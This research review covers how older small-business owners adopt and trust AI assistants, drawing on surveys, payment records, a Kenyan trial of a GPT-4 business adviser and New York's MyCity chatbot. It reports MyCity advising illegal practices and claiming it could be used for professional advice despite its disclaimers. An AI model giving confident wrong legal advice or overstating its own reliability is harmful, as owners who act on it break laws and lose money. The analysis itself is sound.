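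People can also perform worse with a better system because they pay less attention. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. According to Big Think, recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and performed worse than those with the lower-quality AI. Reviewing résumés is an everyday business task, unlike most of the tasks in these experiments.

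People can miss rare errors even when they check for them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people searching images missed targets more often when the targets were rare. An owner scanning 200 correctly sorted invoices for one duplicate payment may have the same trouble. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which participants made automation-bias errors even after opening enough information to see that the computer was wrong.

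People may also miss errors because they run the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They often missed the defects but felt highly confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence. Similarly, a business owner who checks only that a payroll sheet adds up correctly could miss that the assistant applied the wrong overtime rate.

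It is unknown whether rare errors are a bigger problem for older owners. Older adults on the harvester tended to check alarms that had always been right. That habit could help an owner catch a rare mistake in a sum, but it would help less with an employment rule she doesn't know.

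## Surveys and payment records on older business owners

Most participants in the experiments on trust in AI were students or online workers, but banks and pollsters have collected figures on business owners. These figures cover how many older owners use AI and what older people say about trusting it, not whether anyone catches an assistant's mistakes.

### What firms pay for

The largest source, the JPMorganChase Institute's *The AI adoption gap* (2026), tracks payments from small firms' accounts to AI companies. By the end of 2025, 10.3% of firms owned by Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) had paid for an AI service at least once. The share was 16.9% for Generation X, 22.1% for Millennials and 18.6% for Generation Z. Among Boomers, it was similar for men (10.4%) and women (9.9%).

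The gap between the shares of Millennial and Boomer owners who had paid for AI grew from about 2 percentage points in 2019 to 11.8 points in 2025. The relative gap shrank, with Millennials more than three times as likely as Boomers to have paid in 2019 and about twice as likely in 2025. The gap matters for a large part of the economy because over half of American business owners were 55 or older, according to a 2020 Census Bureau finding cited by JPMorganChase. That age range now includes older members of Generation X as well as Boomers.

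Unlike surveys, payment records don't depend on what owners remember or are willing to admit, but they measure spending rather than use. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payments to the providers of more than 500 AI tools to identify adopters among 4.6 million firms with Chase accounts. A florist who paid for one month in 2023 and then cancelled still counts as an adopter, as does a firm that bought AI marketing software and never used a chatbot. The method misses owners who use a free chatbot every day or whose accounting program has AI built in. If older owners are more likely than younger ones to stick to free versions, the payment gap between the two groups exaggerates the difference in use.

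The researchers treated the people authorised to sign on a firm's account as its owners and assigned the firm to the generation of the youngest. A shop whose signers are a 70-year-old and her 40-year-old son therefore counts as a Millennial firm. The rule affects at most about 30% of firms, since 61% had a single signer and 9% had none that the bank could identify. But it removes older owners with younger partners from the Boomer group, and they may be the older owners most likely to take up AI.

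### How much of the gap is age?

Older and younger owners run different kinds of firms, and some of those differences also affect who pays for AI. At the end of 2025, 26.1% of firms with employees had paid for it, compared with 15.3% of firms without. Even if every Millennial-owned firm had employees and no Boomer-owned firm did, staffing alone would account for only 10.8 points of the 11.8-point gap between the generations. The actual difference in staffing must be smaller, so it can explain only part of the gap.

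Industry could explain more of the gap between Millennial and Boomer firms, because adoption ranged from 5.4% in transport and warehousing to 39.3% in the information industry. But the two generations would have to work in fairly different industries. If every firm were in either construction (8.9%) or professional services (30.3%), for example, the share of Millennial firms in professional services would have to be 55 percentage points higher than the share of Boomer firms to produce the whole gap. JPMorganChase compared men and women within each industry but did not do the same for generations.

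New and established firms seem to have taken up AI at much the same time, once cheap chatbots were available, so the age of the firm looks like a weaker explanation than it first appears. Firms that opened in 2025 took six months to reach 10% adoption, while those that opened in 2019 took 77 months. But if firms typically opened mid-year, every group from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% between about June and December 2025.

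Older owners' slower adoption of technology also predates chatbots. JPMorganChase cites Meyer (2011), which found that small and medium-sized service firms with older workforces were less likely to adopt new technology, a pattern that distrust of AI cannot have caused. However, Meyer's finding concerns the age of the workforce rather than the owner, and an older owner may have younger employees who set up the software.

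### What owners say they use

Surveys find much higher use than payment records do. In U.S. Bank's *The Small Business Perspective* (2026), 61% of Boomer owners said in February and March 2026 that their business used generative AI, compared with 80% of Millennial owners. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *For Small Businesses, Optimism About AI Outweighs Concern* (2024) reported that 27% of firms whose owners were Boomers or older had tried AI tools.

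| Source | What it counted | Generation Z | Millennials | Generation X | Boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | Has tried AI tools | 45% (with Millennials) | 45% (with Generation Z) | 42% | 27% (with older owners) |
| JPMorganChase, end of 2025 | Has ever paid for AI | 18.6% | 22.1% | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| U.S. Bank, early 2026 | Uses generative AI | 83% | 80% | 71% | 61% |

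Boomers rank last in all three sources, but the size of the gap varies. In the payment records, they adopt AI at less than half the Millennial rate, while in U.S. Bank's survey their rate of use is about three-quarters of the Millennial rate. The difference is probably due in part to free tools, which payment records don't capture, and to the choice of firms. U.S. Bank surveyed only firms with 2 to 99 people, which excludes anyone who works alone. Its sample included 101 Boomers, so the 61% who use AI has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

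People who work alone run 83.7% of American businesses, according to the Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*. The association's 2026 brief analysed a 2025 survey of a random sample of the population and found that 8.4% of owners who work alone used generative AI, compared with 20% of owners with one to nine employees.

In July 2025, SurveyMonkey (2025) and the broadcaster CNBC found a much higher figure of 33% for firms with up to four employees. They surveyed 1,900 owners who already took surveys on SurveyMonkey's website. That probably matters a good deal, because the Association for Enterprise Opportunity found that 19.3% of very small firms with a website or social media page used AI, compared with 2.8% of those without. Online surveys will tend to miss owners of firms without either. Neither set of figures divides owners by age, but if older owners are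 less often online, online surveys will overstate their use the most.

Older owners are also less likely to be very familiar with AI, but most of the drop comes at around age 45, with almost none after that. U.S. Chamber of Commerce figures show that 19% of owners in the Boomer generation or older called themselves very familiar with it, against 52% of those in the two youngest generations. JPMorganChase reports figures for narrower age bands from a 2023 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. In that survey, 49% of owners aged 18 to 34 were very familiar with AI, as were 43% of those aged 35 to 44, 21% of those aged 45 to 64 and 20% of those over 65. The think tank's later report, *Small Businesses Matter*, likewise found that owners aged 18 to 44 led the adoption of AI. Since the gap is already present by middle age, failing memory or slower thinking in old age probably doesn't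 explain it.

### What older people say about trust

Most figures on trust come from surveys of older people in general. In February 2025, the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 about how much they trusted AI-generated information.

| | All aged 50 and over | Have used AI | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have some or a lot of trust in AI-generated information | 54% | 70% | 34% |
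| Feel confident of spotting its errors | 50% | 57% | 41% |

The other 46% had very little trust in AI or none. Users were twice as likely as non-users to trust AI, so the average describes neither group well. "Using AI" also covered different kinds of tools. *Older Americans are using AI* (Brewer, 2025) reports that half of the respondents had used a voice assistant such as Alexa in the past year, but only a quarter had used a chatbot. Someone who only asks Alexa for the weather has had little chance to judge AI advice about overtime.

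A year later, AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, found that eight in ten people in that age group had used some form of AI. According to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026), 39% of them did not trust it to give accurate information or perform tasks reliably, and 51% considered it insecure or unsafe. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* identifies people over 70 as most needing more confidence and understanding.

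Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi surveyed 286 people in Britain for *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026). The respondents' average age was 73, and about a third had mild dementia or another cognitive impairment. While 98% used web search, only 14% used generative AI. The survey had no question about trust, but respondents mentioned mistrusting the tools and not knowing enough about them. More than half of those who didn't use generative AI were willing to try it.

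Neither the Michigan nor the AARP poll included anyone under 50, so their figures can't show that older people are especially wary of AI, although they are often read that way. Polls that cover all ages give conflicting answers. In a 2024 survey by the research company Barna, cited by JPMorganChase, 45% of Boomers said they did not trust AI, compared with 21% of Millennials and 18% of Generation Z. But when Pew Research Center (2026) asked over 5,000 adults in February 2026 how they expected AI to affect them personally over the next 20 years, the youngest were the most pessimistic.

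| Expected effect on them personally | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Positive | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Not sure | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |

The rest expected good and bad effects in equal measure. ABC News reported that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Yet most adults under 30 use chatbots, while Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) found that most older people do not. People can expect AI to do harm and still use it. The oldest group in Pew's figures stands out for its uncertainty and is no more pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64.

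### Why polls and experiments disagree

In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, Generation Z rated the chatbot less trustworthy than any other generation did, and Boomers' ratings were close to average. Barna's figures suggest Boomers would trust a chatbot least, but both results can be right.

Everyone in the experiment had used voice technology before, whereas the polls include many older people who have never used AI and say they distrust it. That difference alone can make trust differ by age in the polls. Suppose that at every age, 70% of users and 34% of non-users trust AI, as in the Michigan poll, and that 80% of younger people and 55% of older people are users. A poll would then show that 63% of younger people and 54% of older people trust AI, while an experiment that admitted only users would show 70% for both groups.

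The questions in these polls, like those in the Polish survey of people who had asked AI about their health, are about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of scams, job losses or robots in the news. Someone can distrust AI for those reasons and still find a chatbot's answer about Tylenol sensible. The AARP poll found concerns about both safety and accuracy, with more people doubting that AI was safe than that it was accurate.

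Some of the apparent distrust may be uncertainty. Trust and distrust in the Michigan results add up to 100%, so people with no view were counted as either trusting or distrusting. A 75-year-old who has never used a chatbot might reasonably choose "very little" when she means she has no idea. In an experiment, she would have some answers to base her rating on. If uncertainty explains much of the age gap, the gap should shrink when a poll offers "not sure" as an option, and shrink further after respondents have used an assistant for half an hour.

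Researchers could test these explanations together by asking people of all ages the poll question and then having the same people rate a set of answers, some of them wrong. Until someone does, neither kind of result shows whether older people trust assistants too much or too little.

### Distrust and careful use

People who tell pollsters they distrust AI may still act on its advice. If eight in ten people over 50 have used AI and 39% don't trust its accuracy, at least 19% have used it despite not trusting its accuracy. AARP, which describes a gap between use and trust, also found that 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question. Some users who distrust AI may check every answer, while others may follow its advice anyway because the doctor's office is closed. Survey questions about only trust and use can't distinguish between these two groups.

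Trust is equally poor evidence of carelessness. In the Michigan poll, 70% of users trusted AI-generated information and 43% did not feel confident that they could spot its errors, so at least 13% were in both groups. These users may be the most likely to accept wrong answers, but they may also be the most likely to look things up because they know they can't judge for themselves. The poll did not test whether the 57% who felt confident could actually spot errors.

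Averages also hide differences between tasks. For AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), 19 people over 50 kept diaries about AI for three days, and 12 of them gave interviews. Charles, in the oldest group, had AI compare bids for a heat pump but would not use it for health decisions, because he "cannot risk anything being wrong." Mark, in the youngest group, said he might let it invest, but only small sums. Vicki, in the group aged 65 to 79, was trying out AI to sort a year's tax records to match her previous return, which usually took her weeks. Albert, who was under 65, worried that AI would help him so much that he would come to depend on it.

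Charles and Mark describe the kind of trust that Lee and See call specific, and both set their limits according to how serious a mistake would be. If a pollster asked Charles whether he trusted AI, a yes or a no would be misleading. The diaries cannot show how common such caution is among older people, or whether Vicki would notice a deduction in the wrong column.

Surveys could measure behaviour more directly by asking about a specific occasion. An interviewer might ask an owner about the last business question she put to an assistant, what she did with the answer, whether she checked another source, and whether she later learned that the answer was right. She might misremember or exaggerate her diligence, but her replies would at least describe how she relied on the assistant. Measuring calibration would still require an accountant to assess whether the answers she received were correct.

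### Older owners who already use AI

Older owners who use AI are a self-selected minority. Brewer found that people over 50 with better health, more education and higher incomes were more likely to use voice assistants and AI home security devices. Older owners who use AI assistants may differ from other owners their age in similar ways.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 older owners check facts carefully and 80 seldom do. If eight of the careful owners and two of the others take up AI, 10% of the owners use it, close to the rate for Boomer firms in the payment records. A researcher who studied only those ten users would find that 80% were careful and might conclude that older owners are naturally good at handling AI. Only 12 of the 90 non-users, or 13%, are careful. As more of them started using AI, the share of careful users would fall towards 20% even if nobody's habits changed.

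Selection can also work in the other direction. The first owners to take up AI may be the most trusting, and later ones warier. The higher trust among users in the Michigan poll fits this, but it would also fit if using AI leads people to trust it. Following the same owners from before they first use AI until a year later would help separate these explanations.

Bluehost, a company that sells website hosting, reports that 56% of respondents aged 65 and over used AI several times a day, slightly more than the 55% of those aged 25 to 34. This may reflect an extreme case of selection bias. If the survey mainly reached older owners who already did much of their business online, the result is weak evidence about those who still keep their orders on paper.

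### What non-users may be giving up

An owner who never uses an assistant avoids accepting its mistakes but also gets none of its help. Most owners who use AI say it is worthwhile. In the Association for Enterprise Opportunity's brief, 92% of AI users who worked alone reported a positive effect on their business. SurveyMonkey found that 75% of users reported a positive effect, 21% no particular effect and 4% a negative one. Among users in U.S. Bank's survey, 74% of Boomers said AI had saved their business money, compared with 87% of Millennials, though only 61 Boomers answered.

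These figures probably overstate what a typical non-user would gain. Owners who tried AI and found it useless may have stopped using it, and so no longer count as users. People also give generous answers to general questions. In U.S. Bank's survey, 98% of users agreed with at least one statement that AI had helped their business, but 53% also agreed with at least one critical statement, such as that it had created more complexity than value. So at least half agreed with both kinds of statement.

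The link between AI use and growth is also hard to interpret. U.S. Bank found that 81% of growing firms used generative AI, compared with 64% of the rest. AI may have helped them grow, or growing firms may have had more work to use it for. Age could also explain some of the link, because Millennial owners were more likely than Boomers both to use AI and to report growth (76% compared with 54%).

Even so, the possible loss can be estimated for a particular owner. Suppose the 66-year-old shop owner spends six hours a month on reminder letters, product descriptions and emails to suppliers, and values her time at $30 an hour. If an assistant halves the time, she saves three hours a month, worth $90. Rereading the drafts takes half an hour, worth $15, and a subscription costs about $28, the median monthly spending on AI among small firms that paid for it in 2025. She gains $47 a month, or $564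 a year. If she needs ten hours to learn the assistant, she gains only $264 in the first year.

In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses*, 49% of owners already using AI named a lack of technical expertise as a challenge, and 48% had difficulty choosing the right tools. A shop owner may also have nobody to show her how to use them.

Now suppose she refuses to use the assistant for anything because she has heard that it gets tax questions wrong. Her caution about tax may be justified, since one $1,500 payroll error would wipe out more than two and a half years of savings on letters. But she can avoid that risk by taking payroll questions to the labour department and using the assistant only for letters. If she won't use it for letters either, she loses $564 a year without making her payroll any safer.

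Some non-users are right not to use AI. If the owner wrote only one hour of letters a month, halving the work would save her $15, which doesn't cover the subscription. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity found that 32% of owners who worked alone considered AI irrelevant to their business, compared with 21% of those with employees, though both groups were about equally likely to report a lack of technical skill. For owners who consider AI irrelevant, a more trustworthy assistant might change little. A demonstration on their own paperwork would better test whether they are right. One owner told U.S. Bank that AI was irrelevant because the business was "100% manual labor." That may be true of the work itself, but a builder who spends Sunday evenings writing quotes could still save a few hours a month.

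## Field trials and cases of small businesses acting on AI advice

Most owners who use AI say it has helped their business, but they can't know how they would have done without it. A randomized trial can estimate this by giving some owners an AI assistant and comparing their results with the other owners' results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose firms included food stalls, farms and clothes shops.

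### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited the owners in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. They chose 322 at random to receive free access to an AI adviser, which they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and connected to WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to business guides, which they seem to have ignored.

Owners with the adviser could ask any business question and get three to five numbered suggestions, then type a number to read more about one. Otis and colleagues told these owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt. All the owners reported their revenues and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and in up to four more over the next two months.

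On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But owners whose firms had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it than similar owners without it. Owners above the median may have gained more than 15%, though the evidence for this is weaker (*p* = .07). The researchers had planned this comparison before they saw the results, and the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .01).

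If these estimates are right, some owners lost money by using the adviser, and some who didn't have it would have made more with it. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser made no difference. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a current assistant might give better advice and harm fewer owners.

### Questions, judgment or means

Otis and colleagues looked for possible explanations in the owners' messages, the adviser's replies and the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. They were not testing an explanation chosen beforehand.

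| | Below the median beforehand | Above the median beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent, average per user | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Suggestions received, average per user | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with owners without the adviser | +11.9 points | No clear difference |
| Mentioned the adviser, compared with owners without it | No clear difference | +10.3 points |
| Revenues and profits, compared with owners without the adviser | Nearly 10% lower | Perhaps over 15% higher |

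Differences in the questions probably don't explain the results. Both groups asked about similar topics. In a 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The advice was also similar, but the two groups used it differently. Weaker owners more often cut prices or advertised, while stronger owners described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

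However, discounts and advertising probably do not account for the whole loss. The adviser led about 12 in 100 of the weaker owners to mention them. If those 12 alone had lowered the group's average by nearly 10%, each would have lost about 80% of their revenues and profits. Other changes must have hurt too, or owners who would have offered discounts anyway must have offered bigger ones.

The same discount can also hurt a weaker firm more. Suppose two stalls each sell 100 snacks a day at $1, and a snack costs one stall 80 cents to make and the other 60 cents. If both cut the price by 10%, the first must sell 200 snacks to earn as much as before, while the second needs to sell only 134. Even if both owners had equally good judgment, the first would be more likely to lose money.

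In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an April 2026 article for managers, Otis and colleagues attributed the split to whether owners had the judgment to tell good advice from bad. They were more cautious in the 2024 version, where they said they did not know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better or whether the harm came from deeper differences in skill.

Two of the published conversations show why this is hard to settle. A fast-food stall owner in the stronger group objected that a distinctive menu would raise costs and put off customers on low incomes, then asked how to avoid setbacks when trying new ideas. That looks like good judgment. A milk seller in the weaker group tried the adviser's suggestion of selling cheese and yogurt, but couldn't find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the new products. When the seller reported that yogurt had failed, the adviser's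 next suggestions included a workshop on making it at home. The lack of a supplier was a problem of resources, which better judgment might not have solved.

Another trial could separate these explanations by giving every owner the same AI adviser. Some owners, chosen at random, would also get an experienced trader to help them choose among its suggestions, and others would get money and contacts to carry them out. If poor judgment causes the losses, the trader should prevent more of them than the money and contacts do.

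Unlike an answer about overtime, the Kenyan advice also could not be checked against official guidance. Advice to lower prices may suit one shop but ruin another. A small experiment, such as discounting one product for two weeks before discounting everything, is the closest an owner can come to verifying it.

### Little evidence about age or long experience

The Kenyan owners were 26 years old on average. The researchers planned to test whether the adviser's effect varied with earlier performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. They did not plan a comparison by age, which would have provided little evidence about people over 50 in so young a sample.

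Only 16% of the owners had been in business for three years or more, so the trial can't show whether decades in a trade help an owner judge an assistant's suggestions.

Growth data may not show which half of the sample older owners would resemble, because the trial divided owners by revenues and profits. In U.S. Bank's survey, Boomers were less likely than Millennials to report that their firms were growing, which might put more of them in the group that the adviser harmed. But a 66-year-old may have stopped trying to grow because the shop already earns enough.

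It is also unclear how well the trial's results apply to beginners, because the published accounts of the owners' experience with AI contradict each other. The article for managers reports that 80% had never used generative AI, but the paper's appendix gives 36% as the share who used ChatGPT at least once a week. When owners are grouped by the appendix's measure, the adviser's effect did not clearly differ between frequent users and the rest.

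### Newer trials

Later trials leave the same gap. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports a much larger benefit than the Kenyan trial, but from a different intervention. Researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The gains were largest among the startups earning the most at the end of the trial. This resembles the Kenyan split, although that split was based on how well businesses were doing beforehand. A startup looking to rebuild its business around AI also has little in common with a shop owner who wants help with payroll.

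In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people who stood in for early-career office workers to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The model helped on average, but the benefit depended on how well people could draw out, filter and verify its answers. Those who did this poorly gained little or performed worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge of the subject predicted who would benefit.

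That result supports the view that judging AI output is a skill of its own. An experienced owner who expects her knowledge of the business to protect her could therefore be wrong. But people who are studying a subject may not know enough to catch many errors, whereas an experienced upholsterer knows how much fabric a chair needs.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested practice with AI rather than advice from it. Among 52 students, the 36 who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for the rest (*p* = .047). The trial measured grades, so it can't show whether the students would run better firms.

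Two registered trials involve people more like the Kenyan owners. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* involves 600 unregistered firms, and *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), by researchers in Chile and Belgium, tests a short online course. Both could add evidence about age at little extra expense if the researchers recruited enough older owners and compared them with younger ones.

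### New York's official chatbot

Firms in these trials knew they were trying something new, while business owners in New York City got AI advice from the government that makes and enforces many of the rules they asked about. The city launched its MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023. According to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the chatbot would give owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. The announcement also said the chatbot was still in testing.

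In March 2024, the news site The Markup showed that some of the chatbot's answers would lead owners to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips, shops they could refuse cash, and landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for landlords.

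Other journalists found more errors. In *New York City's AI chatbot*, an Associated Press story, Offenhartz (2024) reported that the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. *New York City defends AI chatbot*, in Lincoln Daily News, reported that the chatbot said no rules required employers to give notice of schedule changes.

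Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, saying that technology improves through real-world testing. When the magazine Entrepreneur tried it in April 2024, the chatbot had stopped making some of the reported mistakes, but it still said that shops could refuse cash and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16. An employer who followed that answer for a year would underpay four full-time workers by a total of $8,320.

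The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reported that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building the chatbot's foundations. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026.

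### The city's name and the disclaimers

An official label could raise an owner's trust because she might reasonably expect the city's chatbot to know the city's rules. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher, told the Associated Press that people give government a different level of trust. The head of the city's small-business department said in March 2024 that the chatbot had already "garnered trust". But neither offered a measurement, and it's unclear whether owners trusted the chatbot more than they would have trusted ChatGPT.

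Even a small rise in trust could lead an owner to stop checking answers. In the earlier payroll example, half an hour of checking was worthwhile if the assistant got more than about one in 80 such questions wrong. If the city's name convinced the shop owner that its chatbot erred only once in 100, she would skip the check. Researchers could measure this effect by showing owners the same right and wrong answers with and without the city's logo.

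From the start, the page carried a warning that the chatbot might sometimes produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. After The Markup's investigation, the city told users to double-check every answer using the links provided or its business website, and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. Yet when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, so an owner who missed the notice and asked the chatbot directly would have been told the opposite.

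The chatbot's links did not always help users check its answers. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the answer about tips, which correctly stated that employees must report tips to their employer but wrongly concluded that the employer could keep some of them. The linked page covered reporting tips but not whether an employer could take them, so a careful owner who followed the link would not have found the error.

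Asking owners to check everything also removes much of the reason to use a chatbot. Suppose it takes half an hour to find a rule on the city's website. An owner who asks the chatbot for two minutes and then looks up the rule anyway has lost two minutes. If the chatbot links to the right paragraph, and she can read it in five minutes, she saves 23. Andrew Rigie, who runs an association of New York restaurants and bars, had welcomed the MyCity business site at its launch. After the errors came to light, he said that having to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct "defeats the purpose" (TechRadar, *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*).

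The city also gave the same warning whether owners asked where to find a permit form or asked about firing a pregnant worker, so the warning didn't show them which answers to doubt.

### From wrong answers to documented losses

The reports on MyCity document what the chatbot told people, but none identifies an owner who broke the law because of it, so they provide no evidence about the ages of owners who followed its advice. The OECD entry *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024) lists only potential violations and harm. The reports also can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong, because journalists and members of the public chose the questions and had reason to share the worst answers.

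Tests of other assistants have the same limits. DevelopmentAid's *When small businesses ask AI for help, what do they actually get?* describes putting small-business questions to several chatbots. All of them wrote a good email for a Sri Lankan clothing exporter. But ChatGPT made up a salary figure that could have put a restaurant owner off hiring someone the business could afford, and the owner might never have learned that the figure was wrong. Every chatbot also gave an Indian chili sauce maker detailed advice on European labels without mentioning the Indian licence she needed before she could export, though she would at least have learned about the licence when an official stopped her shipment.

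In 2024, a court ordered Air Canada to refund a customer after the airline's chatbot misstated its refund policy, according to the Associated Press. Air Canada is not a small firm and was not acting on AI advice, but a shop that lets an assistant answer its customers could face a similar claim. Its owner may need to check what the assistant tells customers as well as what it tells her. In the same story, the AP reports that the tax-preparation companies TurboTax and H&R Block drew criticism for chatbots that gave bad tax advice, but it does not describe a business that paid a penalty as a result.

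Small firms' losses could easily go unnoticed. A tax authority issuing a penalty has to identify the rule the firm broke, but it has no reason to record where the owner got the idea. An owner who realises that a chatbot misled her may pay quietly to avoid embarrassment. The lack of named victims in these reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

Trials can detect losses that owners can't see. In Kenya, average monthly profits among owners without the adviser rose by more than a quarter between the surveys before and after its launch. A milk seller with the adviser could have earned more than before, credited the adviser, and still have earned less than she would have without it. An interview with her would not have uncovered the loss, which appears only when researchers compare many owners who had the adviser with many who did not.

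But a trial of that size and length would miss most rare disasters. If bad AI advice led to a ruinous lawsuit for one owner in 1,000, there would be only a 28% chance of even one such case among 322 users, and a two-month follow-up would miss a lawsuit that took three years to arrive. An average change in profits also doesn't show which sentence misled an owner, whereas in the tips case we can see that the answer moved from a true statement about reporting to a false one about ownership, and that its link seemed to support both.

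Government agencies could collect some of the missing evidence. When a labour or tax office penalises a small firm, it could ask the owner's age, where they looked up the rule, and whether they checked it anywhere else. The answers would link each mistake to the owner's age and sources. They would still leave out owners who weren't caught, and those who rejected correct advice and overpaid their tax.

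## Trials of interface changes that support checking

New York's chatbot had a general warning that didn't show business owners which answers to doubt, and links that didn't always lead to the right rule. Researchers have tried other interface changes, such as asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, labelling answers by confidence, and asking for approval before an assistant acts. The only trial in this section that compared a plain chatbot screen with an altered one among older adults included no wrong answers.

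### Source labels and a reminder to check

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep. A random half saw only the answers. The others also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short notice saying that the answer might be incomplete and advising them to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate.

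| | Plain screen | Labels and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened source information at least once | 27% | 42% |

The intention to check rose by about half a standard deviation, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < .001). The average person who saw the additions had a stronger intention to check than roughly 69% of those who did not see them. The additions did not clearly change people's intention to rely on the answers.

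Opening the source information was the only checking people did, and the evidence that the additions increased it is weaker. Of those who saw the additions, 30% had been to college, compared with 14% of the others. After adjustment for education and other differences, the odds of opening the information were 1.76 times as high among those who saw the additions (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 3.27). People who opened it had only tapped a button below the survey questions and seen a brief panel, without comparing the answer with anything.

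The labels had no real sources behind them, so the trial didn't test the hardest part of checking, working out whether a source supports the answer. The questionnaire asked people whether they intended to do what the notice had just advised, and some may have only repeated the advice. About a third of participants had help from a relative or interviewer, who may have read the notice aloud. Among the 134 who had no help, the estimated increase was 0.22 points and could be due to chance (*p* = .08), though a real effect is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

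Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", but their index does not measure it because it does not compare trust with accuracy. They expressed each person's intention to rely and intention to check as standard deviations from the sample average, then subtracted the second from the first. The result averaged 0.29 for the plain screen and −0.29 for the altered one. A score of zero is the average for these 200 people and does not indicate good calibration. None of the answers was false, so lower reliance could be undertrust, as the researchers acknowledge.

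The difference matters to the shop owner who accepted 87 of 90 right answers and 8 of 10 wrong ones, and lost $1,660. If a reminder leads her to accept only six wrong answers and she still accepts 85 right ones, her losses fall to $1,300. If she also becomes wary of everything and accepts only 70 right ones, she loses $1,600. The index could improve in both cases, even though the reminder barely helps her in the second.

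Participants saw the notice twice. An owner who asks two questions a week would see it about 100 times in a year, and the trial can't show whether she would still read it by then.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions make people stop and think before they continue, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for a similar purpose. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

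People who make their own decision before seeing an AI system's advice can still accept bad advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose each case themselves, see an AI system's diagnosis and then decide again. The doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Every doctor decided first, so these figures don't show how much deciding first helped.

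Deciding first could help an owner choose what to check, because when she and the assistant disagree, at least one of them is wrong. How well this works depends on what she knows. In the earlier example, the shop owner was right on 60 of 100 questions, including four of the ten that the assistant got wrong. The table treats these as yes-or-no questions and compares her with an upholsterer who asks about her own trade and is right on 95, including nine of the ten that the assistant gets wrong.

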